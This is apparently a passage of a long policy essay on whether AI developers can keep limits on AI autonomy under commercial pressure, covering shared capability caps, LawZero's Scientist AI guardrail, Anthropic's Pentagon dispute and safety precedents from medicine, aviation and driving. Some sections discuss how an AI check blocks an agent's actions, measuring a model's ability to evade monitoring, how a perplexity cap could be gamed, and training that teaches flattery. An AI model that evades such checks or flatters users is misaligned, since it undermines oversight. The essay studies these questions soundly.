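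Two events in 2026 weaken the claim that no company can slow down alone. After the July break-ins, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold for longer, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, though it had since clarified that it could still choose to pause.

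A pause in releases costs revenue, but it is narrower than the original promise, which also covered training. Both companies acted after a summer of alarming incidents, when continuing as normal might have driven customers away or brought new laws. Their choices show that restraint is possible for a time, but not that either company would keep it up for years while a rival took its customers.

### Proposals for shared limits

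A company loses much less by keeping a limit if its rivals accept the same one. OpenAI suggested in February 2023 that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. No such agreement followed, and developers did not return to the subject until the autumn of 2026.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credited competition with progress and choice, but argued that superintelligence also called for deliberate limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues that common rules would keep careful companies from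 falling behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These gaps matter because an agreement doesn't remove the reward for cheating. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year if both respect a limit. If one breaks it, that company earns $14 billion and the other $6 billion. If both break it, each earns $9 billion. Both earn more if the agreement holds than if it collapses, but each can earn more by breaking it, whatever the other does. A penalty of more than $4 billion would remove that advantage. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty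 would have to exceed $8 billion. California's current maximum penalty for breaking a published safety framework is $1 million per violation.

Developers who share a limit also need a shared way to measure it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recommended perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones, so lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

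Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures too and welcomed the idea of common measures, but identified three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after the first stage of training, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. Developers can also change the number by adjusting how they train or test a model. And a limit on loss would give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous stage.

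Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models illustrate the first problem.

| Model | Loss after the first stage (lower is better) | Score on a general capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Other researchers think the measure would still help. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that openly downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall. If the result applied to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a cap better than nothing but worse than other ways to slow development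 in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A developer could get around the cap, for example, by training a very capable model that never used the letter Z, because the model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was.

Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination would be harder to game, but also harder for rivals to agree on. Companies measure loss with their own code and data, so even loss shows only whether each company's progress is speeding up, not which company is ahead. Amodei also wants legislation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for it. A law could supply the inspectors and penalties that a voluntary agreement lacks.

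All these proposals would limit how capable AI becomes or how quickly it improves, and they could relieve the pressure that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. They would help a developer of bounded AI much less. Developers use reinforcement learning to turn a text predictor into a good agent, so if Kaplan is right, a cap on perplexity alone would encourage them to build more capable agents from the predictors they already have. A company that wanted to keep an approval step would still face rivals that were free to drop theirs.

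## Limits on AI that have held, and what held them

LawZero has made the clearest commitment to non-agentic AI of any developer, and it has no products to sell. Bengio launched it in June 2025 as a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", as quoted in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). He doubted that companies would resist those pressures. At Davos that year, he said of agents, "That's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible", according to Fortune (2026).

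### How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true. The Predictor is meant to resemble a weather model, which forecasts rain without preferring rain or sunshine. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, each a matter of degree. Scientist AI limits the goals and the means to act, but not the intelligence.

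*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes two changes to ordinary training, the first of which is to the data. A language model that learns to imitate text may pick up the goals and deceptions of the people who wrote it. To avoid this, LawZero would label most text as a record that somebody made a claim. If a seller's website states that a pill cures migraine, the Predictor learns only that the seller said so. Another part of the system, the Explainer, generates hypotheses that could account for the claim, such as that the pill works or that the seller profits from saying so. The Predictor then estimates the probability of each.

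As a second change, LawZero would score the Predictor in training only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers often reward a model for answers that people like, which can teach it to flatter or mislead them. YouTube's recommendation system would break LawZero's rule because it learned from how each suggestion affected users' later behaviour.

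LawZero intends the Predictor to check other developers' agents. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch, where the Predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms before the agent acts. In Bengio and colleagues' design, separate software compares the probability of a specified harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if the increase is too large.

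Suppose the software blocks any action that at least doubles the chance of harm. It would allow an action that raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.15% and block one that raised it to 1%. But ten permitted actions that each raised the chance by half would together raise it from 0.1% to more than 5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions.

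Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that causes too much harm even with the check in place. The limit is C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training scores, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

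Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. To let a chatbot gradually damage the mental health of 100 users, the Predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000. Real errors may not be independent, though, and the theorem does not assume independence. Bengio and colleagues also concede that nobody can directly calculate R or C in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but could not prove by themselves that it is small.

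So far this is a safety argument for a design, not a test of a finished product. The paper specifies what labelling text must achieve but does not give a complete method for doing it. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

### What freedom from sales buys

LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected this to fund its work for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A Gates Foundation grant later brought the total to more than $35 million, LawZero reported. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, which will help pay for an office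 in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada.

LawZero has no customers to lose, and donations have given it time to try a different method. Bengio spent about eight months on the mathematics behind the safety argument. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that people in the leading companies were so focused on short-term survival that they worked only on small changes to their current methods. A company that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI could fall behind its main competitor if the project failed.

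LawZero also has far less money. Bengio thinks a Scientist AI on the scale of the most advanced models would cost billions of dollars, and critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter. LawZero must also persuade companies to use a check that will sometimes block profitable actions. If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have supplied more than four fifths of its announced funding. That means LawZero doesn't have to rely on customers, but it does depend on governments. Its nonprofit structure was meant to protect it from government pressure as well as commercial pressure.

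### A step towards agents

LawZero has moved closer to building agents itself. Bengio told Wiblin that the next step after the guardrail was "an agentic Scientist AI". He explained that "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". The system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal while meeting a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirmed that the organization's current research included agentic extensions.

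This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. In his April 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) had already described his approach as perhaps "a path towards building agents that will be safe". LawZero has also kept the Predictor itself non-agentic. Bengio believes he can extend the same mathematical guarantees to an agent, but the July paper leaves the safety case for such agents to future work.

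If LawZero releases an agent, it will have relaxed its limit without any revenue at stake, so the change would not be erosion in the ordinary sense. But demand for agents has still influenced its plans, because a laboratory that wants the industry to adopt its methods has to offer something the industry will use, even if it gives the methods away.

### Anthropic's bar on autonomous weapons

Anthropic kept limits on the use of Claude in 2026, even though it lost a customer as a result. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

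Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from a court opinion:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth told Dario Amodei that Anthropic had to accept such wording by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refused |
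| 3 March | Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The restrictions also cover defence contractors that use Claude for Pentagon work, so Anthropic stood to lose more than its own contract.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful and called it retaliation, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to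 Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The limit held partly because it was in a contract, which the Pentagon could not change without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. In February 2026 it said its annualized revenue was about $14 billion, so the whole contract was worth less than 2% of one year's sales. On the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without its old promise to pause training. A pause would have threatened the company's main business, whereas the weapons bar mostly put its government work at risk. That difference may explain why Anthropic kept the weapons bar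 and dropped the promise to pause, although its leaders may also simply have cared more about the weapons bar.

The case shows that a developer can refuse a large customer, but it provides little evidence about whether developers will limit autonomy in ordinary commercial products. Anthropic barred particular uses of Claude while continuing to sell agents to everyone else. The strongest pressure also came from a government that could punish the company as well as switch to another supplier. A developer that sells mainly to governments would find it much harder to refuse.

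### Products that stay narrow

Medical devices show how a regulator can enforce a limit on an AI system's domain. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, each for a stated use. A company that wants to market its device for a substantially different use generally has to apply again, with evidence. Companies still face commercial pressure to expand a device's use, but they cannot do so just by changing their own policies.

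A device with a narrow domain may still make decisions alone. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and indicates whether the patient should see a specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the image. In a trial with 900 patients, the system detected about 87% of cases and correctly cleared about 90% of the other patients. Regulators could accept the lack of a doctor's approval because the task was fixed and the error rate was measurable. A general office agent has no single task to test in such a trial.

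American law also gives companies a commercial reason to leave some decisions to doctors. Since 2016, certain software that advises doctors has been exempt from regulation as a medical device, as long as the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. A company whose software qualifies can avoid the cost and delay of FDA review, but a rival whose software makes the decision cannot.

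AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has stayed narrow without any such rule. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence, and biologists can test the prediction in a laboratory. Google DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. The system is valuable because its predictions save years of laboratory work, and the ability to send email or spend money would add little to its value.

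AlphaFold supports Drexler's argument that specialised services can be very useful, but it is weak evidence that promises survive commercial pressure, because few customers wanted Google DeepMind to loosen the limit. A general agent can also run AlphaFold as a tool, so a narrow model may end up inside a much less bounded system.

### Laws, platforms and insurers

The European Union's AI Act goes further than product approval by requiring human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Large companies that breach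 the oversight rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. It also does not cover most coding and office agents unless a customer uses them for a high-risk purpose. Companies originally had to comply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A company can relax its own policy more easily than it can relax a law, but legislators can still delay a law under pressure from a whole industry.

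Web platforms limit agents for their own reasons. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies such as Amazon and WhatsApp forbid automated access in their terms of service. It also describes how American anti-hacking law can support them when an agent gets around their technical barriers. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser. Under the rule emerging in that case, an agent needs permission from the platform as well as from its user.

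Here one company restricts another's product for its own commercial reasons. This may prevent some harmful actions, but platforms can also use this power to block an agent that helps customers compare prices. Pattison and colleagues want platforms to allow agents that users have authorised, and to restrict them only to prevent specific harms. Developers also keep finding ways around the barriers, so blocking agents is less reliable than building systems that cannot act.

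Insurance could discourage autonomy if agents cost more to insure than tools. Medicine offers some evidence of this. The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability for the system's performance and took out malpractice cover, so it pays for the risk of removing the doctor. Outside medicine, several American insurers sought permission in 2025 to exclude claims involving AI from some business policies. A blanket exclusion applies to chatbots and agents alike, so it gives customers no financial reason to choose a chatbot.

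Court decisions so far don't clearly penalise autonomy either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling makes a company responsible for its AI's mistakes, but this chatbot had only given information, and the ruling doesn't make an agent more expensive than a tool.

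### Making developers pay for autonomy

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has proposed creating that difference deliberately. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would make developers of such systems strictly liable, so they would have to pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care. Systems lacking one or more of these properties would face lighter rules. AlphaFold is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous, so it would fall outside the strictest category.

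The effect on a developer could be large. In the earlier example, an agent could earn its seller up to $90 more per job than a tool but did $95 of damage to strangers. A seller that had to pay for all the damage would make at least $5 less per job than it would by selling the tool. The proposal would therefore give sellers a commercial reason to choose bounded AI, while still allowing agents whose benefits exceeded their harm.

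Liability would work less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million. Besides liability, Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power developers may use.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technologies, has explored what a wider shift to tools might look like. Its Tool AI scenario, by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, describes a world up to 2035 in which people use powerful AI with limited agency to get many of the benefits they expect from more autonomous systems. Aguirre and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic contributed. The institute presents the scenario as a starting point for criticism, not as a forecast or a recommendation.

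Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred such a future, "at least for the near term". That is weak evidence of wider support, since the institute chose whom to interview. One reader responded that only one of 39 people in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum had voted to ban agents. The project replied that most of its experts saw tools as an interim solution that would give society time to prepare for more autonomous AI. Support for a permanent limit might have been much lower, so the two results may not conflict.

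Competition from abroad is a serious obstacle to both ideas. A country could apply strict liability to foreign companies that sell agents to its residents, just as it applies product rules to imported cars, but it could not easily stop those companies from selling agents elsewhere and using the revenue to build better models. Governments might also exempt their own armed forces. Bengio told Wiblin that technical safety has to come with international agreements, and suggested a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. No such treaty exists, and a country that fears losing a race has a reason not to sign one.

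The definitions would also cause trouble, because a heavy penalty for autonomy gives companies a strong reason to stay just below the legal threshold. A developer might add an approval button and call its agent a tool. Claude Code's users accepted nearly all of its permission requests, so an agent can keep most of its practical autonomy despite the button. A court would have to examine how often people refused and whether they understood what they were approving. Medical device regulators have an easier job, since they can test a device for its stated use.

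A system that clearly qualifies as a tool may not remain one. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent someone from using the Predictor inside an agent, and Bengio warned Wiblin that a person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail. AutoGPT turned OpenAI's existing models into an agent using only a program that called them repeatedly. Lawmakers could make whoever adds the agency liable, but a hobbyist could not pay for a serious accident. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can look for such use and cut it off, but it can't do either once it has released the model for anyone to download.

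## Safety limits in aviation, medicine and driving

Commitments to limit AI are so recent that few have faced commercial pressure for long. Other industries have automated dangerous work for decades, and accident investigators and regulators have recorded what happened when companies wanted to remove a safeguard. Five such cases, with very different outcomes, involve a radiation machine, flights over oceans, insulin pumps, cars that steer themselves and the second pilot in an airliner.

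### A radiation machine that relied on software

The Therac-25, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current as electron treatment, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. If the beam came on at that current with the filter out of place, it could severely burn a patient. The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, devices that stop a machine from running in an unsafe state. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

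Cost is a likely but unproven motive for AECL's decision to rely on software instead of hardware interlocks in the Therac-25. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or were putting more faith in software, but Leveson and Turner could not obtain AECL's internal records of the design. AECL had little evidence that the change was safe. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and, without justification, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

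Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 radiation therapy machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, though only 11 of the machines had been installed. Three of the patients died from the overdose or its complications. One man in Tyler, Texas, was due to receive 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) and may have received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron and quickly corrected it, but the software could miss a correction made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. In a later accident in Yakima, Washington, the operator pressed a button just as a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass and made the software skip a position check.

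The Therac-20 provides the best evidence that the interlocks mattered, because its software contained the same fault that caused the Texas accidents. Students learning to use a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago kept blowing its fuses. The hardware prevented the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

Human supervision also failed. An operator could resume treatment after a minor fault by pressing a single key, and one clinic had about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. The Texas operator was used to harmless interruptions and pressed the key, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly every request. But even an attentive operator would have been misled, because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors and the screen showed far too low a dose.

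AECL resisted the evidence for more than a year. In February 1986 it told the Yakima hospital that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and that apparently no similar injuries had occurred, although it had investigated one in Ontario the previous summer. Canada's radiation regulator had asked in November 1985 for an independent check on the position of the turntable that held the filter. AECL did not install one, and four of the six overdoses came after the request. In February 1987 American and Canadian authorities had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine. AECL's final repair plan, in July 1987, added independent hardware protection.

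This comes close to erosion, since AECL replaced a safeguard with a weaker one and probably saved money by doing so. Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that companies in medicine, aviation and nuclear power still often replaced hardware backups with software.

### Twin-engine flights over oceans

For decades, American airlines could not fly a twin-engine plane more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport, measured at its speed on one engine. The rule dated from the 1950s, when a piston engine failed about once every 4,000 hours. Jet engines were far more reliable, and by the late 1970s Boeing, Airbus and several airlines wanted a longer limit.

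*Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013) gives an example of what airlines stood to gain from twin-engine planes. A flight from St Louis to Paris cost $56,000 in a four-engine Boeing 747 with 370 passengers and $30,000 in a twin-engine 767 with 190. The cost per passenger was about the same, but an airline could make money with the smaller plane on routes that would never fill a 747.

The head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told a Boeing executive that it would be "a cold day in hell" before he allowed such flights. He worried less about the engines than about whether a single one could power the aircraft's other systems, including its de-icing equipment. Boeing added another generator and better fire suppression in the hold, and he reportedly softened his position before leaving office in January 1984. The manufacturer McDonnell Douglas warned of a "totally new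 risk", but it had no long-range twin-engine aircraft to sell, so both sides had commercial interests.

The FAA extended the limit in stages, which the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) sets out.

| Year | Longest permitted flying time from an airport | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes | Caribbean routes only |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
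| 1988 | 180 minutes | At most 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and a year of service at 120 minutes |
| 2000 | 207 minutes | North Pacific only, when conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight |

The FAA normally wanted at least 250,000 engine-hours of service from each combination of plane and engine. At the shutdown rate required for 180 minutes, an engine type would shut down about five times in that many hours, compared with 12 or 13 times at the rate for 120 minutes. That was enough to show roughly whether an engine met the stricter standard.

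If engines fail independently, the chance of losing both during an hour of flight is roughly 2 × r² × T, where r is the hourly failure rate of one engine and T is the number of hours needed to reach an airport. The 2 is there because either engine can fail first, and the other must then fail within T hours. For piston engines and a one-hour limit, the formula gives one double failure every 8 million hours, which matches the figure DeSantis reports. The FAA's 1985 standard gives one every 100 million hours, and the 1988 standard gives one every 400 million or so. By this formula, a double failure was less likely under the longer limits than it had been under the old limit with the old engines.

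Engines do not always fail independently, though. In 1983 an Air Canada 767 lost both engines because the crew had converted units incorrectly and taken off with half the fuel they needed. A review that the FAA commissioned from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the agency for not requiring airlines to practise diversions on one engine, so passengers might be on board the first time anyone tried one. The FAA initially resisted the pilots' union's request for the review, and released it only after a year.

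The safety record since then is very good. Twin-engine planes made fewer than 1,000 of these extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the rate of engine shutdowns fell by more than half. In 2003 a United Airlines 777 reached Hawaii safely after 177 minutes on one engine. DeSantis concludes that no extended flight has been lost to a danger the rules were meant to prevent, though he leaves out some crashes that he attributes mainly to other causes, such as pilot error.

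The FAA created a way for Boeing to qualify the new 777 for long flights before it had a service record with airlines. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Old Faithful*, European regulators were less willing to do this and limited their own airlines to 120 minutes for a year.

The FAA also kept the power to shorten the limit. In 2018 it learned that if one engine failed on a Boeing 787 with certain Rolls-Royce engines, the extra thrust needed from the other could make its blades vibrate and break. The failures were no longer independent, so the earlier calculation did not apply. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) took effect on the day of publication, before any public comment, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. It cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s*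 (2018).

Commercial pressure clearly drove the change to the 60-minute rule, but there was also good evidence that the old limit had become unnecessary. Two of the three rival explanations for relaxing a limit therefore apply here. The change was not erosion, because the evidence came before the change and the FAA required new safeguards.

### From pausing insulin to dosing it

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body. Too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours, while too little does most of its damage more slowly. Pumps originally delivered only what the user had programmed. Manufacturers had an interest in selling pumps that did more, but patients also pushed hard for them. Some grew tired of waiting, built their own automated systems from existing pumps and glucose sensors, and shared the instructions online.

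In the United States, the FDA let commercial pumps take over the work in steps.

| Year | What the pump could newly do by itself | Main trial |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Stop insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell too low | 247 people for three months; overnight exposure to low glucose fell by more than a third |
| 2016 | Raise and lower the background supply of insulin | 124 people for three months; no severe low-glucose episodes |
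| 2019 | Give extra doses to correct high glucose | 168 people for six months; about 2.6 more hours a day in the target range than the comparison group |

The FDA reduced the danger by allowing the safer action first. A pump that can only stop insulin cannot cause an overdose, and a two-hour pause usually does little harm. The FDA allowed pumps to give insulin, which is more dangerous, after patients had used the safer function for several years. AI developers could extend an agent's permissions in the same way, starting with actions that are easy to reverse.

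The trials were too small to rule out rare severe episodes. The 2016 trial covered about 31 years of use in total and had no comparison group. No severe episodes occurred, but the true rate could still have been as high as about one for every ten years of use. The FDA therefore required the manufacturer to keep studying the pump after approval.

These pumps gained autonomy but kept a very narrow domain. They handle one drug, and users of all three systems still had to tell the pump about meals. If the sensor fails, the pump can return to a programmed supply. Strong evidence supports relaxing the old limit, and it suggests that the limit itself was harming patients, who spent more time with unhealthy glucose levels when they had to make every adjustment themselves.

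### Drivers who stop watching

Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it constantly. The car gives warnings if the driver seems inattentive. Drivers often find these warnings annoying, so a company selling the system has a reason to keep them mild.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, examined 956 Tesla crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half, for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla had combined a very capable system with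 weak checks on the driver.

These figures show that many drivers were not providing the supervision that Autopilot depended on. NHTSA did not compare crash rates per mile, so the figures don't show that Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars to strengthen the checks, although it disagreed with the regulator's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks but did not disable automatic steering, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*.

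By April 2024 NHTSA had listed 20 crashes in Teslas that had received the Autopilot recall update, and had opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when the agency's testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

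Tesla later loosened the checks on drivers in its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In 2024 it stopped requiring drivers to touch the wheel regularly as long as the camera could see them watching the road. The camera may have been a fair substitute, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest version would let drivers text at the wheel in some traffic conditions. Allowing texting is much harder to defend, because a driver who is texting is not supervising the car. Most American states also forbid texting while driving.

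Google had faced the same problem in 2012 and reached a different conclusion. It lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, told them to watch the road at all times, and warned that cameras would record them. One employee turned round to look for a laptop in the back seat while travelling at about 65 miles per hour. Google decided that people would not reliably supervise a system that worked well nearly all the time, so it dropped shared control and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

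Safety reasoning therefore led Google towards more autonomy. A supervisor who has stopped watching can be worse than none, because engineers may leave out protections they would otherwise have built. Google also accepted a long delay. Its self-driving business, now called Waymo, opened fully driverless rides to the general public only in 2020, five years after Tesla released Autopilot, and at first limited them to part of the Phoenix area.

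Google's motives were partly commercial, since a driverless taxi could be worth far more than a better cruise control. Its parent company could also afford years of losses. A smaller company with the same evidence might have sold the supervised version and hoped warnings would be enough.

### The second pilot

Large airliners have two pilots at the controls. Many also carried a flight engineer until the 1980s, so the minimum crew has already been reduced. Airlines would save money if they could reduce it again. They carry extra pilots on long flights so that some can rest, and they would need fewer if one pilot could manage the cruise alone. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific on a system to allow this.

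The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this idea and the more radical one of using a single pilot for the whole flight. EASA cited the industry's needs and possible gains in safety and efficiency as reasons for the study. The industry would have to show that either arrangement was at least as safe as two pilots.

According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA's report found that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of two-pilot flights "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". A single pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, and would have nobody to catch mistakes. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that today's technology could not adequately reduce these risks, even if both pilots were present for take-off and landing.

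EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to allow flights with one pilot, and they did not meet it. A modest trial without an accident would not have been enough proof, because pilots seldom collapse in flight. EASA did not find that flying with one pilot would necessarily be more dangerous.

Pilots' unions welcomed the result, but AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* notes that they were worried about job security as well as safety. The article also reports what EASA wants before it reconsiders, including systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and detect security threats. The agency has only paused the work, and better cockpits might eventually meet its requirements, as better engines met the FAA's.

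### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Who decided | Who bore most of the physical risk | How easily outsiders could count failures | How easily the limit could return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The manufacturer | Patients | Poorly, because hospitals did not know of one another's accidents | New hardware, agreed two years after the first overdose |
| Twin-engine flights | Regulators, before the change | Passengers and crew | Well, because every engine shutdown counted | Within days |
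| Insulin pumps | Regulators, before the change | The user | Fairly well, because sensors record glucose continuously | The user can switch automation off |
| Tesla's attention checks | Tesla, with the regulator stepping in later | Drivers and other people on the road | Partly, because many crash reports lacked detail | By software update, which can also loosen it again |
| Two-pilot cockpits | Regulators, before any change | Passengers and crew | Poorly, because the feared events are rare | Not yet relaxed |

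When the regulator made its decision explains more of the difference than whether there was a regulator, since all five industries had one. Aviation and insulin-pump companies had to produce evidence before they could loosen a limit. AECL and Tesla could loosen limits first, and regulators then had to build a case from injuries. OpenAI moved toward this second approach with GPT-3 when it replaced advance approval with monitoring after release.

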